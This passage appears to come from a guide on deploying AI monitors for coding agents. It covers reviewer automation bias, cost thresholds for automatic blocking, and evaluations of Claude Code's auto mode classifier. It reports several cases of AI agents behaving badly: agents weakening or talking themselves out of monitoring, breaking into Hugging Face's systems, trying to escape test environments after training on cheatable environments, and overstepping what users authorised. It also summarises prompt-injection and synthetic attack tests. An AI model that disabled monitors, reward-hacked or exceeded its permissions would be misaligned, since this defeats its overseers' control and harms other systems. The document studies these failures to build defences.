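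Every recommendation in the experiment matched the project's actual decision, so someone who followed the AI blindly would have scored 100%, the same as a reviewer who checked every line and made no mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that they would need to include wrong recommendations to test whether explanations help people notice errors. Similarly, a team that knows its reviewers agree with 89% of flags can't tell whether they are evaluating the flags or just accepting them until it finds out how they respond to wrong ones.

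### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated verdict even when other information contradicts it. Reviewers can accept a wrong flag or treat the absence of a flag as evidence that an item is harmless.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong flags affect radiologists. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with flags from a commercial AI system and once without. Ten of the scans contained at least one wrong flag, and the radiologists did not know this.

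| Three readers in each group | Falsely marked spots rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI → with AI | Recall, without AI → with AI | False positive rate, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year of neuroradiology experience | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% | 19% → 34% |
| Certified radiologists | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% | 30% → 21% |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% | 12% → 6% |

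The least experienced readers gained the most and were also the most easily misled. With AI they found every aneurysm, but they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false marks they saw, compared with 9 of the same spots without AI. The changes in the false positive rate were not statistically significant, and with three readers in a group, one unusual reader could alter the result. Kim and colleagues probably strengthened the effect by showing the readers five correct examples beforehand to build trust and by telling them to look at the AI's marks first.

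*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a simulated test by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience offered less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. The drop would probably be different in daily work, where the error rate and the stakes differ, but experience is not a sufficient safeguard.

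People can show automation bias and still do better overall with AI. In an experiment on reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after AI feedback when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong on the cases people see. In a queue where 58% of flags are wrong, the harm from wrong verdicts has a much larger effect on overall accuracy than it would in this experiment.

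Reviewers' trust in the absence of a flag is harder to measure because it leaves no decision to examine. Many of the readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high recall and were not very concerned about aneurysms it might miss. Some warned that the software encourages complacency. The experiment focused on false marks, so it cannot show how many problems such confidence would lead reviewers to miss.

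Reviewers may also accept a flag they do not believe. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An engineer whose name would appear beside a dismissed security flag may feel similar pressure. The team should therefore tell reviewers in advance that dismissing a flag is acceptable if they record a reason.

### Anchoring and alert fatigue

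Anchoring means that the first answer people see influences their own. In code review, it can affect where people look as well as what they conclude. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review that ChatGPT had written, and the rest from a review that the researchers had prepared to cover every planted fault but presented as automatic.

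Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Reviewers who started from a ready-made review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those who started without one commented on widely differing parts of the code. With ChatGPT's review, reviewers found more minor faults, but the number of serious faults they found did not increase. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

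ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2024, so reviewers using a current model might find a quite different number of serious faults. Their attention would probably still narrow, since this also happened with the complete review. If a monitor misses an attack in one file and flags untidy code in another, reviewers may spend their time on the wrong file.

Larger-scale evidence also gives little reason to expect faster reviews. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an industrial study of 4,335 code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer on average to close. When Rao ran the model inside the build process, the process took 18 to 22 minutes instead of about 8, so Rao moved the model's review to after the build and tests.

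Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many useless alerts. At 4% precision, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it is right 96% of the time. Habit and time pressure encourage dismissal, and the reviewer rarely learns which dismissed flags were correct. Warning signs include falling review times, identical reasons pasted into many records, and more dismissals late in the day.

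Noisy flags can at first make reviewers do too much. Rao's colleagues felt obliged to fix everything the model suggested, so Rao introduced the "[Advisory]" label. Rao's article gives no figures on how much the label helped. If the label appears on most comments, people might eventually start skipping them, so a team that adopts it should track how often labelled comments turn out to be right.

### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

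On August 31, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case in which human review made automated monitoring less effective. The company trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. An environment is flawed if a model can get a high score by cheating, or cannot succeed without cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and human reviewers decided what to do about each flag. The reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so those flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

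Anthropic does not say how many flags the reviewers got wrong, or why. It does say that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repair.

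Wrong dismissals of this kind could do serious damage. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Training on 80 environments known to be bad is also much worse than training on a few that a reviewer missed. Still, Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control may have contributed to the break-ins during security tests described in the previous section.

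The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the owners of the environments to make the monitors more precise. Stricter criteria should reduce incorrect dismissals, but they will also keep some sound environments out of use for longer. The two changes belong together because, if the monitors stay imprecise, reviewers who cannot easily dismiss flags will have more work and may find other shortcuts.

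### What to show beside a flag

Changing what reviewers see can reduce some of these errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared ten arrangements in which paid online participants judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the sentence and reached a verdict with a confidence score. Each group saw different parts of this material, except one that saw none of it.

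The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time. Unaided participants were right 69% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations reached 73%, the only significant improvement. Seeing the verdict together with the evidence and reasoning raised accuracy from 71% to 86% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, but made people do significantly worse than unaided participants on those it had got wrong.

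A monitoring team could show reviewers the relevant lines of the session first and reveal the monitor's reasoning and confidence only when they click. This works less well in a queue made up entirely of flags, because reviewers already know that the monitor found every item suspicious.

The best arrangement may also change as people gain practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test later with the same pool of participants, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made participants less accurate than they were with no aid. Results from the first weeks of an advisory phase may therefore no longer hold later, even if the monitor stays the same.

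Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to when they should see the flags. In a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) offered developers an AI review at the start or help on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, starting with an AI review narrowed reviewers' attention.

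### Designs that keep the evidence sound

The most direct way to measure the monitor's influence on reviewers is to withhold its verdict from them in a random share of cases. The team sends reviewers some flagged sessions without the flag, mixed with unflagged sessions so that reviewers can't tell which were flagged. An experienced person who has seen neither the monitor's verdict nor the first reviewer's later determines the correct answers.

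This takes reviewers a lot of time. Suppose the team withholds the verdict for 20% of the 86 weekly flags and adds the same number of unflagged sessions. Reviewers would have to read 34 sessions a week without a pointer to the evidence. At half an hour each, that would take 17 hours a week, more than the rest of the queue takes. After ten weeks, the blind group would contain about 72 real problems. If reviewers recognised 60% of those and 83% of the problems they saw with a flag, the difference would be 23 percentage points, plus or minus about 12.

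Recording a first judgement before showing the flag needs fewer cases, because each reviewer's judgements can be compared before and after seeing it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled short texts, showed human annotators a language model's answers only after they had given their own. An expert then examined the disagreements. The model had correctly identified some examples that the annotators had missed, which the team could see only because it had kept the first answers. Examining only disagreements would miss errors that the people and the model shared, so the expert should also check some cases where they agreed.

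With this design the team can count how often a flag changes a wrong judgement to a right one and how often it does the reverse. It should also ask reviewers why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave when they reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among an overlooked finding, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was trust in the AI. If a team's reviewers mostly cite trust in the AI, the flags are replacing their judgement more than informing it.

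A first judgement takes time, and the delay may be unacceptable for an urgent flag. The team can apply the procedure to a random sample of flags and exempt the most severe ones, as long as it reports that the results do not cover the exempted flags.

Having a second person review dismissed flags directly addresses the error in Anthropic's case. This reviewer should have no stake in the flagged work and should not know the first decision, so the team has to mix in some accepted flags. Reviewing all 51 weekly dismissals in the example would take about eight and a half hours. If the second reviewer also missed one real problem in six, independently of the first, the pair would miss one of the 36 real problems each week instead of the six the first reviewer would miss alone. They would do much worse if they shared the same misunderstanding.

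Planted cases can test the reviewers as well as the monitor. Three types are useful: a correct flag on a known problem, a wrong flag on a harmless session, and a session that contains a problem but has no flag. The third type measures how much reviewers trust the absence of a flag, which cannot be measured from ordinary records. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are, and somebody must be ready to stop a planted case before it sets off a real incident response. The share of planted problems should stay roughly constant, because changing it can alter how readily people report a problem, as it did in Epping and colleagues' experiment.

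### Labels from reviewers who saw the verdict

Developers usually use reviewers' decisions as labels to evaluate and improve the monitor. If the monitor's verdicts influenced those decisions, developers are partly evaluating the monitor against its own output.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing GPT-4's suggestions changes the labels people choose. In the study, 410 online workers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, either alone or with GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked alone, and with 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how these were presented.

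The model's apparent accuracy rose accordingly. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. These were crowd workers doing a subjective task, so experts checking whether an agent deleted a file would probably be influenced less. Questions such as whether an action exceeded the user's permission are closer to the ones in the experiment.

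Wrong labels can also go unnoticed because they cancel out. In the table of reviewer decisions, reviewers accept 35 flags, so the monitor's precision appears to be 41%, close to the true 42%, even though 11 of the 86 labels are wrong. If developers adjust the monitor to stop flagging everything reviewers dismissed, they will train it to ignore six kinds of session that it had flagged correctly. They should therefore calculate accuracy only from labels that people gave before seeing the monitor's verdict, and have somebody recheck dismissals before using them for training.

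### Expanding the phase at Recidiviz

A team can introduce flags to reviewers gradually. Recidiviz limits how many meetings its tool may process while people are still learning how the tool fails. A second AI system grades the texts, which makes it a monitor in the sense used here.

| Phase | Officers and case managers testing the tool | Human review | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Every text, within two working days | 20 meetings |
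| Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | Every text, with automatic grading in parallel | 50 meetings |
| Capped unsupervised | Up to 10 | 10%, including every flagged text | 200 meetings |
| General availability | Up to 20 | A statistical sample, with automatic grading of every text | None |

People read every text during the first two phases. After that, the automatic grades determine which texts they read. The first two phases therefore give Recidiviz a complete set of human labels for testing the automatic grader. Inagaki does not say whether the reviewers can see the automatic grades during the second phase. If they can, their labels may have the bias that Schroeder and colleagues found.

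The 10% in the third phase amounts to 20 texts at the weekly limit. If that number includes flagged texts, as the wording suggests, a week with 15 flags would leave room for only five texts that the grader did not flag, and a week with more flags would leave reviewers with almost no information about what the grader misses. A separate quota for unflagged texts would avoid this.

The tool moves to the next phase only if its rates of BAD and PARTIAL texts meet a threshold, which becomes stricter as the rollout proceeds. It goes back a phase after a sustained rise in errors. Inagaki gives no figures for the thresholds or for how often Recidiviz has used this rule. After general release, staff still read every text graded BAD or PARTIAL and a sample of those graded GOOD.

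## What to show before flags trigger action

Moving a monitor into the operational phase requires a rule for when a flag is reliable enough to act on, which depends as much on the action as on the monitor.

### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a flagged item is a real problem. Acting on a real problem saves B hours of damage, and acting on a harmless item costs C hours of lost work. Averaged over many flags, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

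p > C ÷ (C + B)

Suppose a real problem would cause damage that takes 200 hours to repair. If wrongly pausing a session wastes one hour, the monitor should pause the session whenever p, the probability that the problem is real, exceeds 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. Even if 199 of every 200 pauses were wrong, pausing would still save slightly more time than it wasted. If wrongly blocking a release wastes 40 hours, p has to exceed 40 ÷ 240, or about 17%, because five wrong blocks waste as much time as one correct block saves.

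These figures are based on a net saving of 200 hours. If a correct block also delays the release by 40 hours, the net saving falls to 160 hours and the threshold rises to 20%. The same correction barely changes the threshold for the pause.

The rule leads to very different results for the monitor in the running example before and after the second-stage filter, which reduces its flags from 1,040 to 86 a week. This comparison assumes that every real problem would cause the 200-hour loss and that the action would always prevent it.

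| Flags acted on each week | Real | Harmless | Net hours saved by pausing | Net hours saved by blocking releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-stage flags | 40 | about 1,000 | 7,000 | −32,000 |
| Flags left after the filter | 36 | about 50 | 7,150 | 5,200 |

The filter makes little difference for pauses, because it avoids 950 hours of wrong pauses but lets through four problems that lead to 800 lost hours. For blocked releases, it turns a huge loss into a gain. A team that approved the monitor for "automatic action" in general would miss this difference, so each action needs its own gate with its own threshold.

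The rule also applies to each flag separately, and average precision can hide flags that don't meet it. The 86 filtered flags have a precision of 42%, well above the 17% needed for blocking a release. But suppose the 43 with the highest scores include 33 real problems and the other 43 include only three. Blocking releases on the lower-scoring half would save 600 hours and waste 1,600. The team should therefore check precision just above the threshold as well as across all flags.

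### Reversibility, delay and repeated stops

C depends on how quickly somebody can undo a wrong action. If an engineer on duty can release a wrongly blocked change within two hours, C falls from 40 hours to two and the threshold from 17% to 1%. An action that destroys work, such as deleting a suspicious file with no backup, has a much higher C. Making the action easier to reverse may take less work than improving the monitor.

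B depends on whether the harm is reversible and whether the verdict arrives in time. If half the verdicts come after the damage is done, the average saving falls to 100 hours, and the threshold for blocking a release rises to 29%.

B should also exclude any hours that reviewers would have saved anyway. Reviewers already read the flags by this stage, so the team has to compare automatic action with the advisory phase, not with having no monitor. Suppose reviewers usually act in time to prevent 150 of the 200 hours of damage. Automatic action then saves only 50 more, and the threshold for blocking a release becomes 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. The filtered flags, at 42%, would narrowly fail. Pausing would still pass easily, with a threshold of about 2%.

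C also tends to rise with repetition. A thousand wrong pauses a week would take up the working time of 25 people, many of whom would start looking for ways around the monitor. A limit on wrong stops per person or team can prevent this, even where the rule alone would permit those stops. Claude Code's auto mode has such a limit. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

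Finally, the calculation assumes that gains and losses average out over many flags. A loss that would close the company doesn't average out, so a team can reasonably act below the calculated threshold to prevent one.

### The evidence to collect

The measures from the first gate still apply, with stricter limits. Automatic action also requires evidence that an advisory monitor can do without.

| Evidence | What the team measures | Why it matters here |
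|---|---|---|
| Precision by severity | Share of real problems among the flags that would trigger this action | Overall precision includes flags that would never trigger it |
| Human baseline | Misses and wrong stops when people decide the same cases without the monitor | Automatic action may replace a better decision or a worse one |
| Log of would-be actions | Each action the monitor would have taken, when, and at what cost | It reveals late verdicts and teams that would suffer repeated stops |
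| Unusual and adversarial inputs | Error rates on ambiguous, rare and disguised cases | Ordinary activity contains too few of them |
| Tested undo | Time somebody on duty needs to reverse a wrong action in a drill | It largely determines C |
| Behaviour without a verdict | What happens when the monitor times out or crashes | An outage could stop all work or let everything through |

Precision at each severity level is often estimated from few cases. If ten weeks in the advisory phase produced ten flags at the top level and three were real, precision is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is far above the 0.5% needed for a pause but below the 17% needed for blocking a release, so these flags can justify only the pause.

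During the advisory phase, while people still make the decisions, the team can log what the monitor would have done about each flag and whether it would have acted before the harm. This log cannot show how an agent responds to being blocked. The agent may find a harmless route, give up, or try the same thing again in smaller steps, so the team should then run a short trial with real blocks on low-risk work.

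For adversarial tests, outsiders should keep some cases that the developers never see. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. On a separate set that Anthropic never had, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This set is more reliable evidence, because Anthropic had worked directly on the shared attacks. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The published account does not cover whether the change also led to more harmless actions being blocked.

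*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, uses a test environment that rolls back any command the approval system blocks and gives the agent the reason. Most of the approval systems it compares judge the same commands in this environment. An organisation could use a similar setup to compare its monitor with its reviewers before giving either the final decision.

A wrong block also has to be easy to lift. According to Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, *Permission modes*, a user can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for the agent to retry. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. This is safer when the agent can try again, but a team that applies the same rule to emergency repairs needs a way for people to override it during an outage.

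### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the best-documented coding-agent monitor whose flags trigger action. Previously, Claude Code asked the user before running most commands or changing files. By March 2026, users were accepting 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. Some avoided the prompts with a setting that turns off the checks.

In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. At launch, Anthropic ran the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action in writing and makes the final decision. The two stages receive the same input except for the last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation. If the second stage confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to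 look for a safer way instead of trying to get around the block.

Besides the 52 real overreaching actions and 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts described in the first section, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. It published separate results for the first stage.

| | Harmless calls blocked, real traffic | Missed, real overreaching actions | Missed, synthetic data theft |
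|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the wrong blocks, but the share of real overreaching actions that were missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

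The cost rule can show whether the second stage is worth having. If one in every 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81 wrong blocks per 1,000 actions and adds about 0.1 misses, or roughly 780 wrong blocks avoided for each additional miss. If a wrong block delays the agent by a minute, avoiding 780 of them saves 13 hours. The second stage is then worth having if an average missed action does less than 13 hours of damage. For actions that could do much more, such as sending customer data to an outside server, a team might do better to block on the first stage alone.

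Applying the first stage alone to everything would block harmless work too often. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried showing the classifier only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. This produced the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

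Auto mode does not treat every action alike. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes four kinds of rule that an organisation can set:

| Rule | What happens to a matching action |
|---|---|
| Ask | Claude Code always asks a person, even if the classifier would allow the action |
| Deny | Claude Code blocks it before the classifier sees it, whatever the user wants |
| Soft deny | The classifier blocks it unless an exception applies or the user asked for exactly this action |
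| Hard deny | The classifier blocks it even if the user asked for it |

An organisation can let the classifier decide on routine commands, require a person to approve every release, and forbid the deletion of backups. A developer can override the organisation's soft rules by adding a personal exception, so anything that must never happen belongs under "deny".

### From opt-in preview to default setting

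The research preview of auto mode, which began on the Team plan on March 24, 2026, was already a limited operational phase. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it. Anthropic warned that the classifier could let risky actions through, particularly when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

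Anthropic then widened access in steps. *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) announced auto mode for the Pro plan, and on July 10 Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users. Until August, when it became the default on three plans, people used auto mode only if they or their administrator had chosen it. Users who had already set another default kept it unless they agreed to switch.

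A default needs stronger evidence than an option. People who turn on a preview have some idea of what it does and can keep it away from important systems, but someone who starts a session under a new default may not have thought about it. Anthropic published several new studies with the August announcement, but not a repeat of the March tests.

From version 2.1.283 onwards, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Non-interactive runs now start in manual mode unless somebody chooses otherwise. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

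The monitor has also changed. The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has loosened some of its rules and tightened others. In March the default rules blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that others work from. Auto mode now generally allows this but still checks the contents of the push. Anthropic has also added many blocks, such as one on requests for a machine's own cloud credentials. The figures of 0.4% and 17% therefore apply to an earlier monitor with different rules.

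### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic justifies the new default mainly by comparing the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt did no damage. The researchers then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

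The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

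If either the classifier or a human approver could have stopped a command, 943 of these commands would have been blocked, only six more than with the classifier alone.

Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved more than four out of five even early in the session.

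The gap is too large to be due to chance, but several features of the study probably made it wider than it would be in real work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and an engineer who would have to repair a damaged production database may read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, which suits a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the researchers used. If they used only a few, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer independent cases than 1,053.

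The study also reports only one kind of error. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison should also count the harmless commands each side blocked. The 0.4% from March makes it unlikely that auto mode succeeded simply by blocking many commands, but that figure comes from a different version and from Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. An independent team could repeat the study fairly easily with engineers working on their own projects, as long as someone ensures the planted command cannot run.

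Even a perfect replication would show only that the classifier is better than inattentive approval. If 1,000 such commands a week reached the classifier, about 110 would still run. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage they could do and what other safeguards are in place, and a comparison with people doesn't measure either.

### Evidence from real sessions and commissioned attacks

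Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones, such harm would be more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage. Users also chose their own settings, and those who approved actions manually may have been working on riskier systems.

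Another test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if three models faced 720 each. The result is encouraging for the agent and classifier combined, but it provides very little evidence about the classifier alone because the mode without it already stopped almost all the attacks.

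### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a service. A fixed policy defines which items the user authorised the agent to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers checked whether auto mode correctly allowed or blocked each one.

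| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreaching actions (March) | 17% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft (March) | 5.7% | same |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers (August) | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions (April) | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined (April) | 70.3% | 31.9% |

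The 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) includes actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, so the last row better measures the classifier's own performance. In that row, the classifier blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall its blocks on these tasks were no better than random.

The combined figure partly reflects the mix of tasks. On job cancellation, auto mode blocked 47% of the unauthorised actions and 11% of the authorised ones, which is much better than chance. The researchers also counted each attempt when the agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, which somewhat inflated the number of wrong blocks.

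When the request concerned a high-impact system, auto mode became more cautious, but mostly towards harmless actions. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of harmless actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest that auto mode could ask for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing. For authorised but risky actions, this would reduce C, since answering a question takes less time than finding another way to do the job.

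Ji and colleagues emphasise that these results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The benchmark deliberately places authorised and unauthorised items side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The researchers used one agent model, ran each prompt once, and had another language model judge the actions. A human annotator agreed with that judge on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The test dates from April, before Anthropic changed the classifier's model and many of its rules.

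The high miss rate nevertheless fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier is weakest at judging how far a user's consent extends. For a gate, the spread between 5.7% and 70.3% is more useful than any single figure. A team whose agents mostly receive precise requests can expect results nearer the low end. If agents receive vague requests to clean up shared systems, the team should test those requests separately before flags trigger action.

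### Keeping a person in the decision

Some argue that a person should keep deciding on consequential actions, because only the user knows what an ambiguous request meant. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

People also seem to pay more attention when they are asked less often about something they understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run individual actions. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the 39% does not prove that they would notice danger. It does suggest that they do not approve everything as readily as they approve individual actions.

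The other view is that the monitor should decide wherever people demonstrably do worse. The first argument assumes a careful reviewer, who is often absent in practice. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, the realistic alternative to the classifier is little or no review, and a monitor that misses 17% of overreaching actions is much better than that.

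In a blog post the day after the August announcement, software developer Simon Willison (2026) took a position between the two. He agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. Such limits reduce B for every action, whoever makes the decision, and they still work when the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistake.

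The evidence favours the monitor for frequent actions that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, where a wrong block only forces a retry and people approve nearly everything. The evidence is much weaker for rare, high-stakes actions that depend on what the user meant. Nobody has published results for human reviewers on AmPermBench, so people might do better there than the classifier or just as badly. A team can find out by planting unauthorised requests among a small number of well-explained approval prompts and counting how many its own engineers refuse. If the engineers refuse most of the planted requests, the team should keep a person deciding on that action. If they approve most of them, the approval step offers little protection, and the team should restrict what the agent can reach before considering handing the decision to the monitor.

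## The operational phase: paging, pausing and blocking

Once a monitor is allowed to act by itself, the team needs a written plan for what happens after each flag. Even a good monitor may achieve little if that plan is weak. In September 2026, a monitor at OpenAI flagged a misbehaving training run within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed.

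### The parts of a response plan

The plan ties each severity level to an action, a responder and a fallback. This one is an invented example for coding agents.

| Level | Example of a flag | Automatic action | Who responds | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edits a file outside its task | Log the flag | A reviewer, at the weekly check | The flag stays in the queue |
| 2 | Agent deletes shared data | Pause the session | The user | The session stays paused |
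| 3 | Agent uses a password nobody gave it | Block the action and pause the session | Engineer on call, within 30 minutes | The page goes to a deputy, and the session stays paused |
| 4 | Agent reaches the internet from an isolated environment | Stop the run and cut its network access | Security and research staff on call, at once | The page goes to the head of security, and the run stays stopped |

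A monitor's severity ratings are among its less reliable outputs, so some concrete events should trigger action whatever their rating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened OpenAI's monitoring. Neither case was rated P0, the highest level and the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. In one case the monitor kept recording findings but its alerts reached nobody, which in effect returned it to the shadow phase. An attempt to turn off monitoring should therefore be enough to stop a run automatically. OpenAI has since updated Auto-Review, the automatic reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, to detect and block such attempts.

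A page should go to a named person with the authority to stop the work. If it goes to several teams at once, each may wait for another to act, so one person should own the alert until somebody else accepts it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal security tests, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant those signs were. The company is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

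A time limit is useful only if it covers the whole delay:

time the agent keeps acting = time to flag + time to answer + time to decide + time to stop

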